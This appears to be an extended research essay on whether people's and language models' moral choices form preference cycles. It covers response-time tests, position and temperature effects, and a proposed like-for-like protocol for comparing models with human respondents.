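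A person's moral judgements can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people showing that the relative morality of two actions in sacrificial dilemmas can reverse when researchers ask for the judgement in a different but equivalent way. A person might rank actions transitively both when choosing between pairs and when rating each action alone, yet put them in a different order each time. A transitivity test that uses only one kind of question would miss this inconsistency.

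## What response times reveal about cycles and noise

Counting choices cannot always distinguish a real preference cycle from mistakes or a changing ranking. Response times can help, because people tend to take longer over choices they find hard. In the kidney surveys, people were slower when they went against their usual choice, which suggests that most reversals come from close decisions rather than rushing. Economists have used this link to argue that some cycles in choices between gambles are real, though chance may explain more of their results than they acknowledge. None of the moral studies discussed so far has used their method.

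### Slow answers and close calls

People answer easy questions faster and more consistently than hard ones. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) build a test of transitivity on these two regularities, which psychologists found more than a century ago. Later research found that people also decide faster on easier choices between gambles, between sooner and later payments, and between options that affect other people's payoffs.

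The link is easiest to check when there is a right answer. In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, a preliminary draft, Duffy and Smith (2023) had 119 people choose between two lines 120 times and paid them more for choosing longer lines. The lines differed by 1 to 40 pixels. People were faster and more accurate when the difference was larger. For a given difference, wrong choices took longer than right ones.

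Kidney choices follow a similar pattern. In Study Two by Boerstler and colleagues, participants took an average of 7.5 to 7.8 seconds on each of the three easy pairs and 8.8 to 9.8 seconds on each of the three hard pairs. Every pair listed the same five features, so extra reading does not explain the slower responses to the hard pairs.

A slow answer suggests that the choice was close, though the respondent may have looked away from the screen. A very fast answer is more ambiguous, because the respondent may have found the choice easy or may not have read it. Some researchers use speed cutoffs to find respondents who answer carelessly. Repeating the pair helps distinguish the two cases, because someone who found the choice easy will usually give the same answer again.

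### Whether people reverse because they rush

Removing fast answers did not raise stability in Study Two, which suggests that rushing did not cause most reversals. In Study One, stability was 96.1% overall and 97.6% among answers that took nine seconds or more, but the differences between cutoffs were not significant.

A more direct test is to compare response times for different answers to the same pair. Boerstler and colleagues did this for the hard pairs in Study Two, separating answers that matched a person's more frequent choice from those that did not. The table gives average times in seconds, with medians in brackets.

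| Pair | Usual choice | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| First hard pair | 10.0 (6) | 11.4 (8) |
| Second hard pair | 9.1 (6) | 13.7 (8) |
| Third hard pair | 9.1 (6) | 12.4 (8) |

Rushing would make the unusual answers faster, not slower. But the analysis was exploratory and pooled everyone's answers. Slower people might also be less consistent, which would create a gap even if nobody took longer over their own unusual answers. However, people's average response times correlated only weakly with their stability in Study Two (−0.16) and not significantly in Study One, so differences between people are probably too small to explain gaps of three or four seconds.

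Keswani and colleagues found a similar link among their 404 respondents. They rescaled each person's response times from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest, which removes differences in general speed. After adjusting for how close each choice was and how many features people relied on, stability was 8 points lower at 1 than at 0. A pair that someone typically answered at the midpoint of their range would be about four points less stable than one they typically answered at their fastest.

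Some people may still have reversed their answers because they rushed and gave the patients little thought. The 153 respondents whose answers and session models were both unstable answered faster, on average, than the 55 who had unstable answers but stable models. The rescaling makes this comparison less certain, because one long pause pushes the rest of a person's times closer to zero.

We can't tell from these studies whether people would reverse less often if they slowed down, because difficulty affects both speed and consistency. Slowing down might not help, judging by Duffy and Smith's experiment, which doubled what people could earn from each choice in alternating blocks. When the earnings were doubled, people took longer and looked at the lines more often, but they were no more accurate. Extra effort might help more with a kidney choice, where a respondent can miss a feature by reading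 too quickly.

### How response times can identify a cycle

Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If they have a ranking and the cycle is noise, at least one of the three choices contradicts that ranking. Mistakes are most common in close calls, and people take longer over close calls, so at least one choice in the cycle should tend to be slow. A cycle of only fast choices is harder to explain as noise.

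Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this idea into a stricter test, which requires many answers to each pair. In effect, they sort a person's answers to a pair from fastest to slowest and keep a running count of As and Bs. If A is never behind, they conclude that the person prefers A. If each option is behind at some point, the pair is inconclusive, even if the person chose A more often overall.

In symbols, let *p*(A, B) be the share of answers that choose A, and let *F*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) be the share of those A answers that took no longer than *t* seconds. The person prefers A if

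*p*(A, B) × *F*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) ≥ *p*(B, A) × *F*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)

for every time *t*, and the preference is strict if one side is larger for at least one *t*. When the test finds A preferred to B, B to C, and C strictly to A, the researchers count the cycle as real.

The running count also helps to identify people whose rankings change. Suppose someone follows each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time, so that their usual choices form a cycle, like those of the adviser in the previous section. They choose B over A only when following BCA, which puts the two far apart, with B first and A last. Their B answers should therefore be among the fastest, and A should fall behind at the start of the count. Someone with a real cycle would choose B over A only when the choice felt close, so their B answers should be slow.

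This reasoning holds for any model of error in which errors average out to zero, provided that a stronger preference at the moment of choice always produces a faster answer.

### Cycles in choices between gambles

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied both versions to two existing experiments, in which people chose between gambles with larger prizes and gambles with better odds. In the first, by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people saw each pair 12 times in each of four conditions. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people saw each pair 20 times while in a brain scanner.

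In the rough version, a pair counted as fast for a person if their average time on it was below their median for all decisions. An "apparent cycle" in the table means that a person's more frequent choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. The analysis also includes cycles of four and five gambles.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent cycles made up only of fast choices | 54% | 90% |
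| Possible cycles in which the strict test settled every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those settled cases that were real cycles | 19% | 14% |
| Apparent cycles that passed the strict test | 19% | 40% |

The strict test confirms far fewer cycles than the rough one suggests. The other apparent cycles remain unresolved, because a cycle that fails the strict test could still be real.

The 90% is less impressive than it looks. The second experiment had five gambles, which form ten pairs. If only half of those pairs had counted as fast for each person, apparent cycles made up only of fast choices could have been at most a tenth of all possible cycles, but they were 14%. Most pairs must have counted as fast for many participants, so a cycle caused by noise could easily contain no slow choices.

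The strict test has a different weakness. One participant in the second experiment chose between pairs of three gambles, a 41% chance of $400 (A), a 38% chance of $425 (B) and a 35% chance of $450 (C). They chose A over B in 65% of answers, B over C in 90%, and C over A in 60%. All three preferences passed the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat this as a real cycle that no transitive model with noise can explain.

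But 60% of 20 answers is only a 12 to 8 split. Someone who guessed on that pair would get a split at least that uneven half the time. If their speed had nothing to do with their choice, the option that won 12 to 8 would never fall behind in 38% of cases. Over all possible splits, 20 guesses would appear to reveal a preference about 35% of the time. (These figures ignore the smoothing that the researchers apply to response times, which would change them somewhat.)

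Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that someone who is indifferent cannot produce a revealed cycle. This is true if the researcher knows the exact probabilities and response-time distributions. But 12 or 20 answers give only estimates of these, and the researchers check whether the estimated difference keeps the same sign, without allowing for sampling error. Some of the 19% and 14% could therefore be due to chance, though how much is unclear.

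In the second experiment, participants chose the worse gamble about 22% of the time on filler questions where one gamble was plainly better. Those who made this mistake more often did not have significantly more revealed cycles, but a study with 30 participants could have missed a moderate relationship.

Other evidence suggests that the revealed preferences are not mostly chance. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's response-time method predicted new choices between gambles in two datasets more accurately than standard estimates of people's preferences did. A method that mainly picked up chance would not do this, although the response-time method could predict well on average and still produce some false cycles.

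The common cycles also have a plausible explanation. People often accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, did so again, and then gave up all the extra odds to get the larger prize back. However, the paper's list of these cycles appears to contain an error. Among people whose preferences over one set of four gambles the test had settled, it lists more than half as having one cycle and more than half as having its reverse. The two figures can't both be right, because nobody can have both cycles.

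*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) still calls violations of transitivity rare and subject to debate.

### When speed has other causes

The method depends heavily on response speed being a good sign of how strongly someone prefers an option. If speed were unrelated to preference, A answers and B answers would have the same distribution of times, and the more frequent choice would lead at every point in the count, apart from chance variation. The test would then classify every cycle in a person's usual choices as real, including the one in the adviser's choices of meeting place, even though the adviser has a ranking of the places each day.

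Anything else that changes response times, such as practice, makes this mistake more likely. In Duffy and Smith's experiment, answers became faster over the 120 choices, while accuracy fell by three or four percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in speed was nearly one and a half times the difference in response time between the closest and the easiest pairs. A fast answer late in the experiment was therefore not good evidence of an easy choice.

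The gap in response times that the method relies on also shrank. Wrong answers were clearly slower than right ones at the start, but by the end the estimated difference had fallen by 60% to 85%, depending on the statistical model.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the sessions and found no significant difference in the share of revealed cycles. This is some evidence that tiredness did not create the cycles, but it does not show whether people sped up or how much any speed-up affected the test. A better check would be to adjust each response time for its position in the survey and rerun the test.

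Carelessness in an online survey could also produce cycles that look like cycles of easy choices, because someone who wants to finish and collect the payment will tend to click quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that distracted people usually answer slowly, so distraction should not create cycles of fast choices. That is reasonable for a supervised experiment in a laboratory or scanner.

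### Whether the method would work for moral choices

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' review of earlier transitivity research covers gambles, delayed payments, consumer products, medical treatments and sexual partners, but names no moral dataset. Most of the moral datasets described so far are unsuitable. Boerstler and colleagues recorded response times, but the repeated pairs in Study Two contain no triads. Freedman and colleagues asked about every pair of eight patients, but did not collect the repeated answers that the test requires. The study of 28 people that tested moral choices for transitivity is a better candidate if the researchers recorded response times.

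Speed would also be a weaker guide to kidney choices than to gambles. People took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to choose between two gambles, each described by one prize and one probability. They took 8.5 seconds on kidney pairs and probably spent much of that time reading. The easy and hard kidney pairs differed by only about two seconds on average, while the times on a single pair had a standard deviation of eight to ten seconds.

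Moral choices may also be slow or fast for reasons unrelated to closeness. A respondent who never doubts which patient should get the kidney may still hesitate because the other patient could die. Another may find two patients almost equal but answer quickly by applying a tie-breaker, such as who has waited longer. The test would wrongly classify the first choice as close and the second as a strong preference.

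Results for gambles may still be a good guide to some moral cycles. The health service patients in the experiment by Voorhoeve and colleagues formed a similar series of small steps, and many participants seemed to ignore small differences in health but not large ones. If people apply that shortcut quickly and confidently, the response-time test should detect the resulting cycles. Loyalty, fairness and care do not form such a series, so the results for gambles are a much weaker guide to how often cycles occur among them.

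A moral version of the test would work best with short, quickly read phrases like those Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues used. Researchers would need to begin with practice questions, repeat all three pairs of each triad many times, and adjust the response times for practice effects. They would also need to simulate people who have a ranking but make ordinary mistakes, to estimate how often the test would wrongly indicate a real cycle.

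## What standard to hold a language model to

A language model can produce fewer preference cycles than people do and still make incoherent moral choices. Noise may cause many of the cycles in people's answers, but it can explain few of the cycles in a model that hardly ever reverses an answer. A fair test would show every pair in both orders and measure whether the model produces more cycles than expected from its own unreliability. Researchers have so far tested people and models in different ways, so the main results are hard to compare.

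### How a model's answers vary

When a language model answers a question, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and software then draws one at random. If the only sensible answers are "1" and "2", their probabilities correspond to how often a person would choose each option if asked many times. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and lowering it makes the most likely token come up more often. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats each token as having a utility plus random noise, with the temperature multiplying the noise.

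When there are two possible answers, sampling divides the model's log-odds by the temperature. The table applies this to two models with the leanings of Cara and Eve, the invented respondents who both choose A over B and B over C 60% of the time. Cara also leans towards A over C, which fits a ranking, while Eve leans towards C over A, which completes a cycle.

| Temperature | Likelier answer | Reversals on an identical prompt | Cycles with Cara's leanings | Cycles with Eve's leanings |
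|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% | 21% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0, both models always give their most likely answer, so neither reverses itself when given an identical prompt. One never produces a cycle and the other always does, even though the temperature hasn't changed either model's underlying leanings. So perfect repeatability is not evidence that a model has a consistent ranking, and a cycle rate means little unless the temperature is also reported. If a model reasons before answering, random sampling also affects the reasoning, so two runs can reach different conclusions even if the final answer is nearly certain once the reasoning is done.

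Some models also favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. People may do the same, but the kidney surveys swapped the patients' sides between repetitions, so the human reversal rates already include any position effect. A model's reversal rate excludes this effect if the same prompt is simply repeated. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which compared 20 models, those with strong position effects were more likely to have cycles in their preferences.

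*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that position effects accounted for most of the inconsistency when models judged summaries of articles. Among triads in which the answers stayed the same after the summaries in each pair switched positions, at most 1.7% were cyclic. That figure is low partly because dropping answers that changed removes the closest pairs, where cycles are most likely.

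Rewording a question can also change the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models 2,939 moral conflicts from an online advice forum and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. It first measured how often each model repeated its verdict on the unaltered text. Alterations tended to change the verdict in the same cases where a model's verdicts on the unaltered text were already inconsistent, as one would expect if both depend on how evenly balanced the conflict is.

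Models do not get tired, and if researchers start a new conversation for every question, earlier questions cannot cause practice or memory effects either. This removes a source of human error, but it also removes the consistency that memory can give people's answers.

### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The team queried them between January and April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The team left out Anthropic's Claude, whose token probabilities are not available.

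Each question described two wrongs, one sentence each, and asked the model to answer with only the number of the worse one. The wrongs came in six blocks of decreasing severity, each with one example for each of the seven principles. In the most severe block, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty), and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). Every model judged all 21 pairs in each block in both orders, so 5 models, 6 blocks and 2 orders gave 60 choice sets.

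The team read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of collecting repeated answers. It then checked each set for weak stochastic transitivity and for the strict variant, which uses a 90% threshold. To test the random utility model, it checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce all 21 probabilities.

| Model | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strict variant | Random utility model | Same ranking or cycles after a swap |
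|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Swapping the options changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases, and in eight it changed whether the answers met weak stochastic transitivity. These changes ranged from small to very large. The two rankings can be compared in the 14 cases where the answers fitted a ranking in both orders. The swap reversed at most three of the 21 pairs in each of the nine such cases from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but it reversed 17 to 20 pairs in the five from the other three models, nearly reversing the ranking.

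A position effect is the most likely reason. If a model tends to choose whichever wrong comes first, and physical care usually comes before loyalty, the answers can form a neat ranking with physical care near the top. Swapping the options then reverses the ranking. The ten choice sets behind those five cases all count towards the 36 passes, but they are poor evidence of a moral ranking.

Two of the four cases that stayed the same after the swap were cycles rather than rankings. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had the same cycle in both orders. It involved a staff member who talks over a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. A general preference for the first or second option cannot explain a cycle that stays the same when the order of every pair is swapped. These two cycles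 are the best candidates in the data for real circular leanings, although some of the probabilities could be only just past a half.

Of the 36 cases where the answers fit a ranking, physical care came first or second in 28, and authority and loyalty took the bottom two places in 20. This may reflect the examples more than the principles, because human raters had judged the physical-care example more severe than the loyalty example in every block.

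The team also averaged each model's 12 choice sets. Four of the five models then met both weak stochastic transitivity and the random utility model, and all four ranked physical care as worst and loyalty as least bad. Most of the 28 people in the human study did the same. Wasson and colleagues call this agreement an artifact of averaging and say the averaged rankings match none of the separate sets. That is true of three models, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block.

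Averaging over blocks mixes judgements about different acts and can hide inconsistency. Averaging over the two orders is easier to defend, because it cancels much of the position effect. Gemini's averaged ranking matches GPT-5.2's, which suggests that Gemini's position effect was masking a weaker moral leaning.

### Why these results cannot be set beside the human ones

All 28 people in the human study passed both tests, but this doesn't show that the models did much worse, because the human test allowed for sampling error. A person fails only if the observed proportions break a rule by more than chance could plausibly explain, whereas a model with an exact probability of 49% fails if the ranking requires at least 50%. Even if a person's true tendency were 45%, a researcher would need about 620 answers to that one pair to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50%.

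In the experiment where 18 students chose between gambles, 29 of the 54 sets of answers passed only because of the allowance. Some of those sets surely broke the rules through sampling error, which exact probabilities do not have. Others may have contained small real violations that would count against a model.

The random utility model is especially easy to fail without an allowance. At least three of the eight choice sets that met the strict variant still failed the random utility model. This can happen when a language model chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 90%. The triangle sum is 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.90 = 1.08, which exceeds the limit of 1, even though the ranking A, B, C predicts at least nine answers in ten. A person with the same tendencies who answered each pair 20 times would often pass.

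The human study may also have pooled different examples of each principle, since Wasson and colleagues cite it as a study that combined answers across items, conditions or blocks. Their averaged results may therefore be the most comparable to the human ones. Four of five models pass both tests, and none meets the strict variant. Similarly, the 28 people passed both tests, while a low-error variant performed poorly. These results don't show whether people would also look erratic if researchers tested each block separately.

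### Tests that allow for noise

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) allowed for sampling error in models' answers. They tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles, including Tversky's, and wrote the numbers in six formats. They collected 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order, using a fresh prompt for every question. They counted a violation of transitivity only if the data favoured unrestricted probabilities over a transitive statistical model by more than about three to one.

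There were 11 violations in 600 tests, ten of the random utility model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from a single small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, so a trivial change of format may matter.

The low rate is not strong evidence of stable preferences. A model that always chose "Gamble 1" would choose every gamble exactly half the time once the researchers combined the two orders. It would satisfy both models of transitivity, as would a person who guessed.

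In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for inconsistency in models' moral choices beyond ordinary noise. Seven openly available models, some of which reason before answering, chose which of two characters to sacrifice, drawn from a set of 50 from the Moral Machine. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

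The baseline gives each character one fixed score and adds independent noise, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Any such model obeys strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the winner does in the more lopsided of those two pairs. On the Moral Machine choices, all seven language models broke this rule by more than the baseline allows. With the prompt and order fixed, their average shortfall exceeded the baseline's by 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

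A shortfall can occur without a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 75%, the rule fails but the ranking A, B, C still fits. Showing the options in a fixed order also holds a position effect constant but doesn't remove it. However, the main analysis pooled both orders equally, which cancels a constant advantage for the first option. It still rejected the baseline for nearly all combinations of model and task.

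Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model draws on several rankings, so its pooled answers can form cycles for the same reason that majority votes can. Mixtures of up to five rankings usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with some of the largest gains on the Moral Machine. But this explanation is incomplete, because the method found only one ranking in Gemma 4 31B, and that model's shortfall was still 3.3 points above the baseline.

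Needing several rankings to explain a model's moral comparisons does not necessarily mean that the model has several moral outlooks. Some models also needed more than one ranking to explain their comparisons of city populations. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. City populations have only one correct order, so inconsistencies of this kind must be errors.

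Reasoning before answering seems to help. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reasoned first complied better with four rules of rational choice, including transitivity. The transitivity questions included moral triads, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that causes a death. Few of the choices in that example are close. The test also treats answers that change with the order as failures of a different rule, so its transitivity score does not capture the whole problem. The reasoning models in Chawla and colleagues' study still departed from the baseline.

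More capable models also tend to have fewer cycles. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 on items from Quora, and −0.60 after the researchers excluded models with strong position effects. On a second set of items, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25 and not significant. Pokharel and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that models often make intransitive judgements and that weaker models do worse. Results for early-2026 models may therefore overstate the problem in newer ones.

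### No more cycles than people

One possible standard is that a model's answers should contain no more cycles than people's answers to the same questions. This standard has practical appeal because a hospital deciding whether to consult a model or a committee has to compare them as they are, including their noise.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) judges models against human consistency, though it tests rewording rather than cycles. It gives people and models reworded versions of questionnaires on sexism and morality, and counts a model as an outlier if its consistency is far outside the human range in either direction. People may also read a reworded item differently, so it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model.

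A related practice is to score a model's predictions against people's own retest agreement. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans built from interviews and surveys. The best simulation by an off-the-shelf model matched 72.8% of a person's answers to a general social survey. The same people matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later, so the simulation reached about 92% of human retest agreement.

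Retest agreement is a useful standard for a language model, but a model can exceed it. If a person gives the same answer to a two-option question 80% of the time, and the differences come from independent errors, the error rate is about 11% per answer. A model that always predicted the person's underlying preference would then match 89% of single answers, which is 111% of the retest score.

Park and colleagues also found that the simulations repeated their own answers 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the people they imitated. That extra consistency is a flaw in a simulation, because people do sometimes change their answers, but it could be an advantage in a model that gives moral advice.

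The human cycle rate is a poor standard for advice. It depends on how close the pairs are, how tired people get and how many careless respondents remain in the sample. A model could also meet it while repeating the same few cycles every time, because people's scattered mistakes produce more cycles in total. As the temperature table shows, changing one setting can alter a model's cycle rate without changing its leanings.

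### No more cycles than the respondent's own noise predicts

A second standard applies the same rule to every respondent. Researchers use the respondent's own reversal rate to predict how often noise alone would produce cycles, then check whether the actual cycle rate is higher. If the error rate is constant, the predicted cycle rate is half the reversal rate.

This standard comes closest to separating noise from circular preferences. It does not penalise people for slips or use human error to excuse a model's repeatable cycles. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* applies similar logic by measuring each model's own consistency before counting changes caused by rewording.

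The weakness of comparing a model's cycles with the number its reversals predict is that unreliable respondents are allowed more cycles. A model that guesses would pass, because it would produce as many cycles as its reversals predict. At temperature 0, the predicted number is zero, so even one cycle among nearly tied options would count as excess. Researchers therefore need to report reliability separately and measure noise at the setting people use.

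The result also depends on the model of error. Chawla and colleagues assume that each option has one score and that noise is independent, which rules out two options being hard to compare when their scores are far apart. Estimating a separate error rate for each pair allows for this but requires many more answers.

### No cycles in majority answers

The third standard, weak stochastic transitivity, requires a respondent's more frequent answers to fit a ranking, regardless of the rate of cycles. For a single-token answer, it doesn't depend on temperature, since temperature changes how often the likelier answer appears but not which answer is likelier.

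Some researchers would require this kind of structure of a model regardless of how people choose. Wasson and colleagues argue that a model whose choices fit no ranking cannot be weighing moral values against one another on a single scale. Their test makes no assumption about how the model works and needs no human benchmark.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) makes a broader case based on theorems showing that choices satisfy certain rules if and only if some objective could explain them. Researchers can check the rules using only a model's own answers, without deciding which objective is right. The check requires enough questions to exhaust a human respondent, but a model can answer them easily. Andrews also cites work showing that models with intransitive preferences are exploitable. Such a model could accept a series of trades that leaves it with the same goods it started with but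 less money.

Moral advice involves no such trades, but cyclic preferences still let whoever orders the questions influence the outcome. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide who gets a kidney, and the model prefers patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the hospital compares A with B and then the winner with C, C gets the kidney. If it starts with B and C, A gets it. This is not acceptable just because people are inconsistent too.

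This standard may be too strict because it requires a single ranking. Song and colleagues warn that enforcing transitivity could make a system inflexible. Wasson and colleagues note that a model serving many people might properly draw on several moral outlooks, in which case the random utility model, which allows for several rankings, would be the better test. They suggest using the 90% standard instead where a strict protocol governs decisions.

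A model that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 51%, has almost no preference among the three. Yet it fails a transitivity test in the same way as a model that makes each choice with a probability of 99%. Researchers should therefore report how far the probabilities are from 50%.

Passing a consistency test does not make a model's morality good. Andrews stresses that "coherence is not sufficient for good behavior", since a model could coherently pursue a terrible objective. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a verdict stays the same when the order changes from whether it stays the same when a user gives a slanted account. It found that training models to reward their own moral arguments made them more decisive but easy to sway.

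The majority standard is the most defensible of the three for a model that advises on individual cases, provided the model must also meet a minimum level of reliability. The noise standard is better for testing whether cycles are real. The human rate matters most when the aim is to imitate people.

### An invented model that passes and fails

Suppose people and a model each judge 100 separate triads many times. People have a constant error rate and reverse 20% of their answers between passes. Noise alone would produce ten cycles per pass at that rate, and they produce ten. The model has a firm ranking in 94 triads and answers against it 1% of the time. In the other six, it has no moral leaning and chooses the option listed first 99% of the time.

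The researcher shows A before B, B before C, and C before A in every triad. In the six triads without a leaning, choosing the first option then produces a cycle in 97% of passes. The last column of the table gives the results when the researcher instead randomises the order separately for each question.

| Per 100 triads | People | Model, fixed order | Model, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 20% | 2% | 5% |
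| Cycles predicted from reversals | 10 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Cycles observed | 10 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Triads with a cycle in the true majorities | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the fixed order, the model has fewer cycles than people but nearly seven times as many as its own noise predicts, so it meets the human standard but fails the other two. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the model has circular preferences in six triads.

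When the order of the options is randomized, the model passes all three tests. Each choice in the six triads becomes an even split, which produces cycles a quarter of the time, as the higher reversal rate predicts. The apparent circular preferences were a position effect, and the model has no preference in those triads. The overall reversal rate of 5% still looks low, so the researcher has to examine individual pairs to find those where the model chooses by position alone.

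If A had also always come before C, the fixed order would have hidden the problem, and the model would have passed every standard with six meaningless rankings. Something similar may explain the rankings that almost reversed in the study by Wasson and colleagues.

### A like-for-like comparison

A fair comparison would treat each model as one respondent, give it the same questions as people and analyse its answers in the same way. A study of seven moral principles could follow these steps.

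1. Choose one short example of each principle and give people and models all 21 pairs as forced choices, in the same words. If the study uses several sets of examples, analyse each set separately. Averaging can create cycles as well as hide them. Suppose the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 90%, 60% and 90% in one set and 20%, 90% and 0% in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages of 55%, 75% and 45% form a cycle.

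2. Collect 20 answers to each pair from every respondent, ten in each order. Spread people's questions over several sessions, and repeat some pairs within a session to keep changes of mind out of the noise estimate.

3. Draw the model's answers at the temperature its users get, with reasoning switched on if they would normally have it on. Record the exact version. Exact probabilities are worth reporting as well, but the comparison with people should use the same number of sampled answers.

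4. Start a new conversation for each question. Then repeat the survey with all the questions in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. The second version is closer to the position of a person who remembers them.

5. Estimate each pair's reversal rate from half of the answers, both within each order and across the two. The difference between the two rates shows how much of the inconsistency comes from position. Use the rates to predict the number of cycles, and count the actual cycles in the other half of the answers.

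6. Apply the same tests of weak stochastic transitivity and random utility to everyone, with the same allowance for sampling error. Run simulated respondents who guess, or who always choose the first option, through the same analysis to see which standards they would pass.

7. Add triads with a factual ranking, such as the populations of cities. Any cycle there must be an error, so these triads show how many cycles each respondent produces when circular values cannot be the cause.

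8. Compare each model with the whole range of individual people, not just the average person. Repeat the survey in a few equivalent wordings and report the differences between them separately, because 12 versions of a survey given to one model are not 12 respondents.
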